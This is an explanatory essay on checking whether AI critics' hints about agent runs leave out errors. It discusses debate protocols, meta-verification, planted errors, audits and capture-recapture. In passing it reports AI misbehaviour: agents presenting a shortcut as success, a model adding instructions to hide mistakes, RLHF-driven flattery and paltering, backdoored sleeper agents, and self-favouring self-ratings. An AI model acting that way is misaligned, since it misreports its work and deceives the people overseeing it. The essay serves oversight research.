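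In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic because people with little time can't check a long text either. That is a fair argument for using a reward model that hasn't read the text, but a weaker one for making a model answer questions about a text it hasn't seen. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about careful training, but it is still relevant to hints, because a rater who scores a hint about a 200-step run without reading the run is in much the same position as that reward model.

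Separately from this experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured. One was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, much as the hint about the greeting does. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues also accept that such incentives have misled people in real products, but attribute this to training on users' reactions instead of paid raters' judgments. A company that tuned its hints on reviewers' clicks would run the same risk.

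None of these studies trained a model to give hints. CriticGPT's training came closer to this. Its raters knew where the planted bug was, so they could mark down a convincing critique that missed it.

### Hiding an error on purpose

Some models fail to report faults they have detected. For example, some agents presented a known shortcut as a successful strategy, and an OpenAI model added instructions to hide mistakes. The faults were in the models' own work, where approval could bring a reward. A separate critic has no such incentive unless its training or instructions create one, so these cases are weaker evidence about critics.

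Researchers have also deliberately built models that hide flaws, such as "sleeper agents", which write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. A probe on such a model's activations recognized the flawed programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, but when Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models, it did little better than chance. Training on approval may produce misleading answers without any internal state that resembles deliberate deceit, or the probe may have learned something specific to sleeper agents. The test can't distinguish these explanations. Sleeper agents also show only that concealment is possible, not how often it arises in ordinary training.

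### When silence gives the sender away

Even a sender who wants to hide bad news can't always do so. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analysed a salesman who has data about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. He may withhold data or be vague, but he can't lie, for instance because the customer can test the product.

The same reasoning applies to a model that has written a program and run 100 tests on it. Suppose the program passes 90, 60 or 30 tests, with equal probability. The model can show the test log or stay silent, but can't forge the log, and its reward rises with the number of passes the reviewer expects. The reviewer knows that the log exists and works out what silence means:

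| Results that silence might hide | Reviewer's estimate after silence | Who does better by showing the log |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 60 or 30 | 60 | A model with 90 |
| 60 or 30 | 45 | A model with 60 |
| 30 | 30 | Nobody, because silence already reveals the result |

Vagueness doesn't help either. If the model reports "at least 30", the reviewer assumes exactly 30, because a model with a better result would have given the higher figure. Milgrom proved that at every equilibrium of his game, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. (An equilibrium here is a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing, with a buyer who always acts on what a report implies.)

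*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) extended the question to several senders who compete to influence a decision. Competition may be unnecessary if the reader is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the senders want, but it isn't generally enough if the reader is unsophisticated or not well informed.

### Why silence can protect a model

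Milgrom points out that his result relies on the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". A reviewer can't verify such a statement from an AI system. A model that doesn't mention an error may be hiding it or may never have detected it.

A little doubt about this is enough to stop full disclosure. Suppose that only half of the models in the example have run the tests, and that the reviewer can't tell which ones. A model without a log has to stay silent, and its program passes 60 tests on average. A model that knows of a result of 30 can now hide among these. After silence, the reviewer's estimate is

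(1/2 × 60 + 1/6 × 30) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 52.5.

Models with 90 or 60 still show their logs, but the model with 30 withholds its log because silence raises the reader's estimate by 22.5 points, to 52.5. Even if 90% of the models have a log, the reader estimates 37.5 for a silent one, so the model with 30 still withholds its log. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) proves for a broad class of such games that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the reader can't tell whether the sender is informed.

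What the sender hides depends on its aims. In one analysis of company managers, a manager who only wants a high share price withholds the worst news, while a manager whose interests mostly match the investors' discloses very bad news but withholds moderately bad news. If AI systems behaved similarly, a system that mostly shared the reviewer's aims would report a disaster but might still leave out an ordinary fault.

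Hints also differ from Milgrom's market because a salesman with a good product has data to show, while a model that has found no errors usually can't prove there are none. The model conveys this good news by flagging nothing. If reviewers treated every unflagged step as suspect, they would have to check the whole run, and the hints would save them no time.

When a reviewer has limited attention, a critic can mislead them by choosing which real faults to report. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the *k* most favourable ones. Similarly, a critic with something to hide can report only the most trivial faults. If it has found eleven typos and one fatal bug, and the reviewer has time for five comments, it can list five typos. Its precision is then 100%, because every comment is correct, even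 though it left out the fatal bug.

Milgrom's buyer protects himself by assuming that everything left out is no better than the worst item on the list. Real reviewers may instead assume that whatever is left out is fine, like the programmers who trusted code because it wasn't highlighted. Reviewers also can't tell the critic's motive from the list. About a quarter of the AI criticisms that scientists rated for Kim and colleagues were correct but minor, and nothing suggests that the AI reviewers were hiding anything.

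### Giving a second model a reason to object

If a reviewer can't infer what one model has left out, another model could earn a reward for pointing it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models against each other. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

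A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose a model claims that there are 19 prime numbers up to 64, when there are 18. It has to give a figure for each half of the range, and the figures must add up to 19, so at least one must be wrong. It gives 11 for the numbers up to 32, which is correct, and 8 for the rest, which should be 7. Its opponent disputes the upper half, and the model has to split that half again. After six splits, the only remaining dispute is whether 49 is prime, and the judge only has to check that 49 = 7 × 7.

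Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a similar exchange about a large code change. A reviewing model objects that a function returns a wrong value. The model that wrote the code traces the calculation, and the reviewing model disputes one call to a software library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing model replies that the company runs a different version. The human judge can settle this by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the code. The debate produces an unusually good hint because it ends at a specific place with a claim a person can check.

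In theory, with perfectly skilled debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions come with a quickly checkable proof. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs competed to convince it.

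Debates in ordinary language are harder to assess. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies in which debate led to more accurate judgments than advice from a single model that argued for a randomly assigned answer. But they note that most of this work measures whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real flaw. A debater could win by attacking a sound step in a bad argument, and the reviewer would then correctly reject the argument but put the error in the wrong place. They also warn that debate may favour the answer that is easier to defend over the more accurate one. Simply showing people both sides may not help either. In the study by Jain and colleagues, one argument for and one against a sentence didn't improve people's judgment of it.

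### Knowing that there is a flaw but not where

The debate about prime numbers works because the opponent can tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. When people debated physics questions, the dishonest side could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. Both sides may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong.

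Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims is false, but an opponent who always knew which one to dispute could find the factors, which is far too hard. Splitting the ranges further repeats the problem. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain why factors are hard to find. But they also describe a general method. The dishonest debater keeps adding claims that an honest one might make, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is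 wrong, about five of ten such independent claims will be false on average, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones.

A judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and also depend on every step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a step chosen at random is sound 99.9% of the time. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the largest disagreement about any single end point was between about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

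*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters may be unable to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, because it may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust debate only when the argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter.

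### Estimating instead of locating

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low or too high. The debate continues inside that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. In the last round, the prover's reward is

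a × (h − p),

where p is the estimate, h is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 if not, and a is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it accepted it. The estimator gets the negative of this. Earlier rounds use the same rule, but compare p with what the next set of estimates implies.

Say one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and calls the estimate too low, its average reward is

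0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0,

and calling it too high does no better. The obfuscated argument earns nothing. If all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, the same estimate of 0.9 earns it 0.1 every time. The prover also earns more when the estimator's opening estimate agrees with its original claim, so if the estimates are accurate on average, it does best by making true claims.

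For an honest prover to win, it must be able to answer every subquestion that comes up, and the argument must be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4, so a 1% error rate in each study can overturn it at most 4% of the time. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, so a 1% error rate in each step could make it fail every time if no two errors ever coincided.

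Many agent runs resemble the 100-step argument. In the hotel example, one wrong currency makes the whole estimate wrong. An agent could make its argument more stable by adding independent evidence, such as a second source for the price or several overlapping tests of a program. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and suggest that future protocols might use a proof checker such as Lean to verify mathematical subclaims.

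The guarantee also applies only to average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so it can't serve as a training method. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments with language models to future work.

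Even if training produced such an estimator, it wouldn't locate the flaw for the reviewer. If one of an argument's ten subclaims contained a hidden flaw, the estimates would justify distrusting the argument, but the reviewer would still have ten subclaims to check.

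## How can a hint be checked for honesty?

Hints can mislead a reviewer by reporting problems that don't exist or by leaving out real ones. The reviewer can check a reported problem on the spot, because the hint names the problem and its location. When a hint is missing, the reviewer doesn't know where to look and can't tell whether the model hid the error or never detected it. The reviewer can only estimate how many errors the hints leave out, and test whether the omissions favour the model.

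### Evidence a reviewer can check

A tool can require every hint to come with evidence that a person can check without understanding the rest of the work, such as the two conflicting prices in the hotel run.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a contest between eight models on this principle. The models write mathematical questions, answer one another's questions and criticize the answers. Each criticism must include a *witness* that proves the error and can be verified by a judge from a short excerpt. The witness could be a counterexample, a failing test or a wrong line of algebra. Other models judge it, and when they disagree, a human decides. A critic can also object that an answer omits steps a judge needs to check it, so a model can't protect a weak answer by being vague.

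A valid witness proves that the answer is wrong. If these critics don't produce one, the answer could still be wrong. Some tasks, such as judging whether an essay is persuasive, have no witnesses.

The evidence needs checking even when the verdict is right. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review code for 114 faulty digital circuits and a correct version of each. The models rightly called a circuit faulty 1,309 times, and their explanations named the real defect in 94% of these cases. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty circuits and correctly explained only 41% of them. Someone who counted its verdicts would greatly overestimate how often it locates the fault.

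False alarms were the larger problem. The models rejected correct circuits 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. In some rejections they misapplied a rule of the programming language, and in others they relied on requirements that the specification didn't contain. These results are another reason to test a tool on correct work.

A model's accuracy can also depend on whether it gives its verdict or its reason first. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict first. In 15 answers, a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Asking for the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average in three models that usually gave short answers. Telling these models to trace the logic didn't help if they still had to give the verdict first. A tool should therefore make the model write out its evidence before deciding whether to flag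 a step.

### Repairing the flagged place

Evidence can confirm a hint that is irrelevant to the error. The missing greeting in the hotel agent's draft is easy to verify, but it has nothing to do with the wrong price. A repair test, which compares reruns with and without the correction, can show that adding the greeting doesn't fix the price.

In the first section's example, correcting the currency at step 4 raised the hotel agent's chance of success from 10% to 95%. Adding a greeting at step 6 instead would leave it at 10%, so the missing greeting doesn't explain the failure.

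*CausalFlow*, which also tests steps by repairing them, found a repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs. It executed the repaired work only on the programming tasks, which account for 201 of those repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed, and that prediction can repeat the mistake of the model that gave the hint.

The repair also has to be small. On the programming tasks, Self-Refine, in which a model revises its answer using its own feedback, fixed 80.3% of failures and CausalFlow fixed 41.2%, but Self-Refine changed more of the text. A large rewrite may be the better way to get a working program, but it is weaker evidence of where the fault was, because it can remove a fault that nobody located. The repair also mustn't contain the final answer. If someone corrects the agent's plan at step 1 by adding the right total, the agent can copy the total into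 the email, and the plan will look like the cause of the failure.

A failed repair doesn't prove that a hint is false. If the agent had also kept the wrong number of guests, correcting the currency alone would still produce a wrong sum. The developer can repair all the flagged places together and, if that works, undo the repairs one at a time to see which were necessary.

### A second model that confirms the problem exists

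Checking every hint by hand takes time, so developers have trained models to do it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the clearest example, a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks mathematical proofs. They call the check *meta-verification*. The training worked as follows:

1. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs. A complete proof got 1, one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0.
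2. A model called the verifier read each proof, listed its problems and predicted the score. Its reward was R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.
3. This reward ignored the list of problems, so a verifier that predicted the right score could invent every problem and still earn full marks.
4. Mathematicians then rated the verifier's analyses, also with 0, 0.5 or 1, on whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings.
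5. Training of the verifier continued with the reward

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required form and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

Take a proof with three fatal errors, and assume that the meta-verifier follows its instructions perfectly:

| Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports all three errors, predicts 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
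| Reports one of the three, predicts 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports one real and one invented error, predicts 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only invented errors, predicts 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no errors, predicts 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The verifier had learned to justify its scores better. But both quality figures came from the meta-verifier, which also supplied the training reward, so part of the gain could come from analyses that suit the meta-verifier in particular. Ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence that the analyses improved.

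The table also shows that the method doesn't check whether a verifier reports every error. A verifier that reports one of three errors scores as high as one that reports all three. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must even accept an analysis that found no errors in a proof with obvious ones. During training, the expert score penalizes a verifier that reports no errors in such a proof. In everyday use there is no expert score, so the meta-verifier can catch false hints but not missing ones.

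*CAPE* (2025) uses meta-verification as a filter that deletes a reported problem unless a second model confirms it. It reports that verifiers invented problems 19% of the time without this check and 4% with it. A filter can't add a missing hint, though, and it may delete some true ones. Chen and colleagues, who studied model-written answer keys, point out that reviews that only remove entries shift the remaining errors towards omissions.

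*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores omissions by comparing a verifier's analysis with expert notes. It records whether the verifier found the first fatal error, whether it found the smaller errors and whether it reported any false ones. This is a good way to evaluate a tool, but it needs expert notes for every proof, so it can't check hints about new work.

### Asking a model what is missing

A study of medical notes suggests that asking another model whether the hints left anything out won't work well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs for a judge model, which was given the transcript of a consultation and a note about it. Some notes were missing one fact, and others had one added or altered. The judges scored the faulty note below an otherwise identical correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but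 in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

Different wording and repeated votes didn't solve the problem. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. When the model did this in a single request, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the complete ones. With separate stages, it flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively.

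For hints, a second model could list what the result must get right and check each item against the run, without seeing the first model's hints. Nobody seems to have tested this method on hints, and it missed most omissions even on medical notes. A reviewer therefore still needs an estimate of what the hints leave out.

### Planting errors

Suppose a developer plants 20 errors in copies of some runs and the hints point to 15 of them. The estimated recall is 75%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 53% to 89%. If the hints pointed to 75 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 66% to 82%.

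The developer can use this figure to estimate how many real errors the hints missed. If the hints found 12 real errors and recall is 75%, there were about 12/0.75 = 16 real errors in total, so the hints missed about 4. If recall is 53%, the low end of the range, they missed about 11, and if it is 89%, the high end, they missed 1 or 2.

The calculation assumes that the tool detects real errors as often as planted ones. Mahmud tested this on 42 circuits, each with one version containing a real bug from a code-writing model and another containing a planted bug that changed a single operator. The 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so they missed real bugs about three times as often. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to notice because they sit in code that a model generated to look right.

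Planted faults can also be harder to find than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how often models find the root cause of a fault in a data-processing system. GPT-5 succeeded on 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones, and GPT-5 mini on 19% and 45%. The real faults came from only ten incidents, and nearly all were mistakes in logic that caused no visible error. None of the planted faults were of that kind. CriticGPT's planted bugs were also harder for people to find than natural ones. Because the difference between planted and real faults can go either way, a developer can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

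Planted errors may be more reliable for comparing tools than for measuring recall. In DataTrace, the three models ranked in the same order on both kinds of fault, although with only three models this could easily be a coincidence.

Planted errors that look realistic aren't necessarily representative of natural ones. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experienced Python programmers couldn't reliably tell model-planted bugs from natural bugs. But a critic could still find one kind easier to detect than the other.

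Each planted error also needs checking. Mahmud found that 6 of the original 120 "faulty" circuits worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the apparent misses. Omissions are particularly hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in another form or the note no longer read naturally.

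Developers can test hints without planting errors by keeping old hints and scoring them against errors that were found later. These errors are real, but the sample leaves out any that nobody has discovered. Planted errors have a similar gap, since people can plant only the kinds of error they can think of. If the hint tool misses the same kinds of error that the person or model left out when planting, its estimated recall will be too high.

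### Auditing what the hints left unmarked

A random audit looks for real errors among the steps that the hints didn't mark. Suppose a reviewer reads 60 of these steps, chosen at random, and finds no error. If a share p of all unflagged steps were wrong, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

If the error rate were 5%, a reviewer who read 60 steps would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. A clean audit of 60 steps therefore can't rule out an error rate of almost 5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of steps read, which here is 3/60 = 5%. To bring it down to 1%, the reviewer would have to read about 300 steps without finding an error.

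The unflagged part can contain most of the errors even when its error rate is low, because it is so large. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked 46,479 passages of translated Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their risk of error. A panel of models then labelled 3,000 passages from all levels of risk. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would have caught an estimated 40% of the major errors.

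About 2.9% of all passages contained a major error, so the other 80% of the text had an error rate of only about 2.2% but held 60% of the errors. An audit of 60 random passages from that part would find no major errors about a quarter of the time. The study also sampled more efficiently than a purely random draw would, by taking extra passages from the high-risk end and correcting for this when it calculated the overall rate.

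An audit requires a random choice of steps, because a reviewer who picks whatever looks suspicious will learn little about the steps that look fine, where unflagged errors are likely to be. The reviewer must also be able to recognize an error on seeing it. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the errors, finding none in 60 steps is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. An error that neither the hint tool nor the reviewer can recognize will never be counted, however many steps the reviewer reads.

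An auditor can't recognize some errors by reading a step on its own. Step 4 of the hotel run looks fine until the reviewer compares it with the price list at step 2. An auditor should therefore read each sampled step together with the earlier steps it relies on.

### Comparing two independent searches

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Software engineers have applied this method, called capture-recapture, to code inspection since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

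Say a reviewer finds 12 errors in a run and a critic finds 15, and 9 are on both lists. The critic found 9 of the reviewer's 12, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all errors, its 15 errors imply a total of

12 × 15 / 9 = 20.

Together, the two found 12 + 15 − 9 = 18 different errors, so about 2 remain. The estimate is sensitive to small changes. With the same list lengths but only 8 shared errors, the estimated total would be 22.5, with 3 or 4 remaining. Any false hint on the critic's list also inflates the estimated total, so the reviewer should check both lists before counting.

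The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that the critic is equally likely to find an error whether or not the reviewer found it. This assumption fails if the reviewer sees the critic's hints first. If the reviewer accepts all 15 of the critic's errors and adds one more, the estimated total is 16 × 15 / 15 = 16, and it looks as if no errors remain because the reviewer copied the critic's list.

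The estimate is also wrong when the reviewer and the critic share blind spots. Suppose the run contains ten more errors that neither can detect. Their lists and the estimate of 2 remaining errors stay the same, but the true number is 12. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that real software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads it to underestimate the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found substantial underestimates and concluded that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A reviewer with one critic should therefore treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

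Adding AI critics is easy, but they may not be independent. When Mahmud asked three models to judge each circuit five times, 93% to 94% of the circuits got the same verdict every time, and a majority vote didn't improve accuracy. If two searches by one model both return the same 15 errors, the formula gives a total of 15, with none left to find, even if the run contains more. Critics from different companies are a better choice, but Kim and colleagues' study of paper reviews showed that their findings overlap too. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found the same pattern when models and human experts named the limitations of papers.

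People and models can also miss the same error because neither has the information needed to see it. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A sensible database query counts the rows that name the state and returns 2. The right answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now puts the state in the site's code. Every reviewer who works only from the column names will probably accept the 2. Someone who maintains the data could spot the error at once, so a reviewer with different knowledge may help more than several extra critics.

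### Do the omissions favour the model?

A model with a recall of 75% may be missing errors at random, or it may be leaving out the ones that count against it. To tell these apart, a developer could compare its recall on errors it has a reason to hide with its recall on equally difficult errors it has no reason to hide. For example, an agent might have a reason to hide that it falsely claimed to have read a file, but not that the file contains a wrong date. No published study seems to have run this test on hints, so what follows is a proposal.

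In the closest experiment, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes. The same action appeared either in a new message from the user or as something the model had just done itself. Models often rated the action more favourably when it appeared as their own, especially when they really had produced it.

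When a model rated its own code changes in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response, and the ratings rose most for incorrect code. Telling a model outright that it was the author had little effect. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

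For hints, the main difficulty is making the two groups of errors equally hard to detect. A reference model with nothing to gain or lose can help. Let N be recall on the neutral errors and E recall on the errors that count against the tested model. The suspicious part of the gap is

D = (N − E) for the tested model − (N − E) for the reference model.

Suppose the tested model finds 80% of 200 neutral errors and 60% of 200 errors that count against it, while the reference model finds 78% and 74%. The reference model's gap of 4 percentage points suggests that the second group is slightly harder. Subtracting it from the tested model's gap of 20 points gives D = 16 points, with a 95% range of about 4 to 28. With only 20 errors in each group, the range would be about −22 to 54, so the test needs far more errors than a rough estimate of recall does.

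A stricter version would use identical errors and change only what the model is told about the consequences of its report. The developer would tell it in one condition that the report will decide whether its work gets approved, and in the other that the report has no effect on approval. Any consistent difference in recall must then come from what the model was told.

A gap still doesn't prove deliberate concealment. Khullar and colleagues doubt that their effect has the same origin as strategic cooperation between scheming models. A model may just be less critical of its own work. In either case, the developer should have a different model look for these errors.

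Finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Planted errors and unusual instructions about consequences could arouse that suspicion. A developer can reduce the problem by using real errors from past work and hiding the test among ordinary tasks.

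### An order of work for the reviewer

Taken together, these findings suggest that reviewers should look first without hints, then use the hints, and then audit some of what the hints left unmarked. For a batch of agent runs, this could work as follows:

1. The reviewer writes down what each result must get right and searches for errors for a fixed time, without seeing any hints. The reviewer records every error found. This protects the independence of the two lists. It also matters because reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments seldom added their own, as McAleese and colleagues found.
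2. The reviewer opens the hints and checks the evidence for each. If a hint is important but its effect is unclear, the developer repairs that place in an isolated copy and reruns the task.
3. The reviewer counts the confirmed errors on each list and on both, and estimates how many remain. If the estimate is high, the search continues. A low estimate isn't a reason to stop, because of shared blind spots.
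4. A random-number generator picks unflagged steps from the whole batch. The reviewer reads each one along with the steps it relies on.
5. If the audit finds an error, the reviewer looks for the same kind of error in the other runs and increases the size of the audit.

The developer should also measure the hint tool's recall from time to time, using both planted errors and real ones found later. It should plant the errors only in copies, so that none reaches a client.

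Suppose the batch has 25 runs of 40 steps each, and the hints flag 100 of the 1,000 steps. To save time, the reviewer could read five randomly chosen runs in full and spend only a few minutes on each of the others before opening the hints. Even if an audit of 60 of the 900 unflagged steps then finds no errors, about 43 could remain among the 900. That may be acceptable if the likely errors are typos in internal notes, but not for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending the hotel email. The reviewer should therefore check every such action, whether or not it was flagged or randomly selected.
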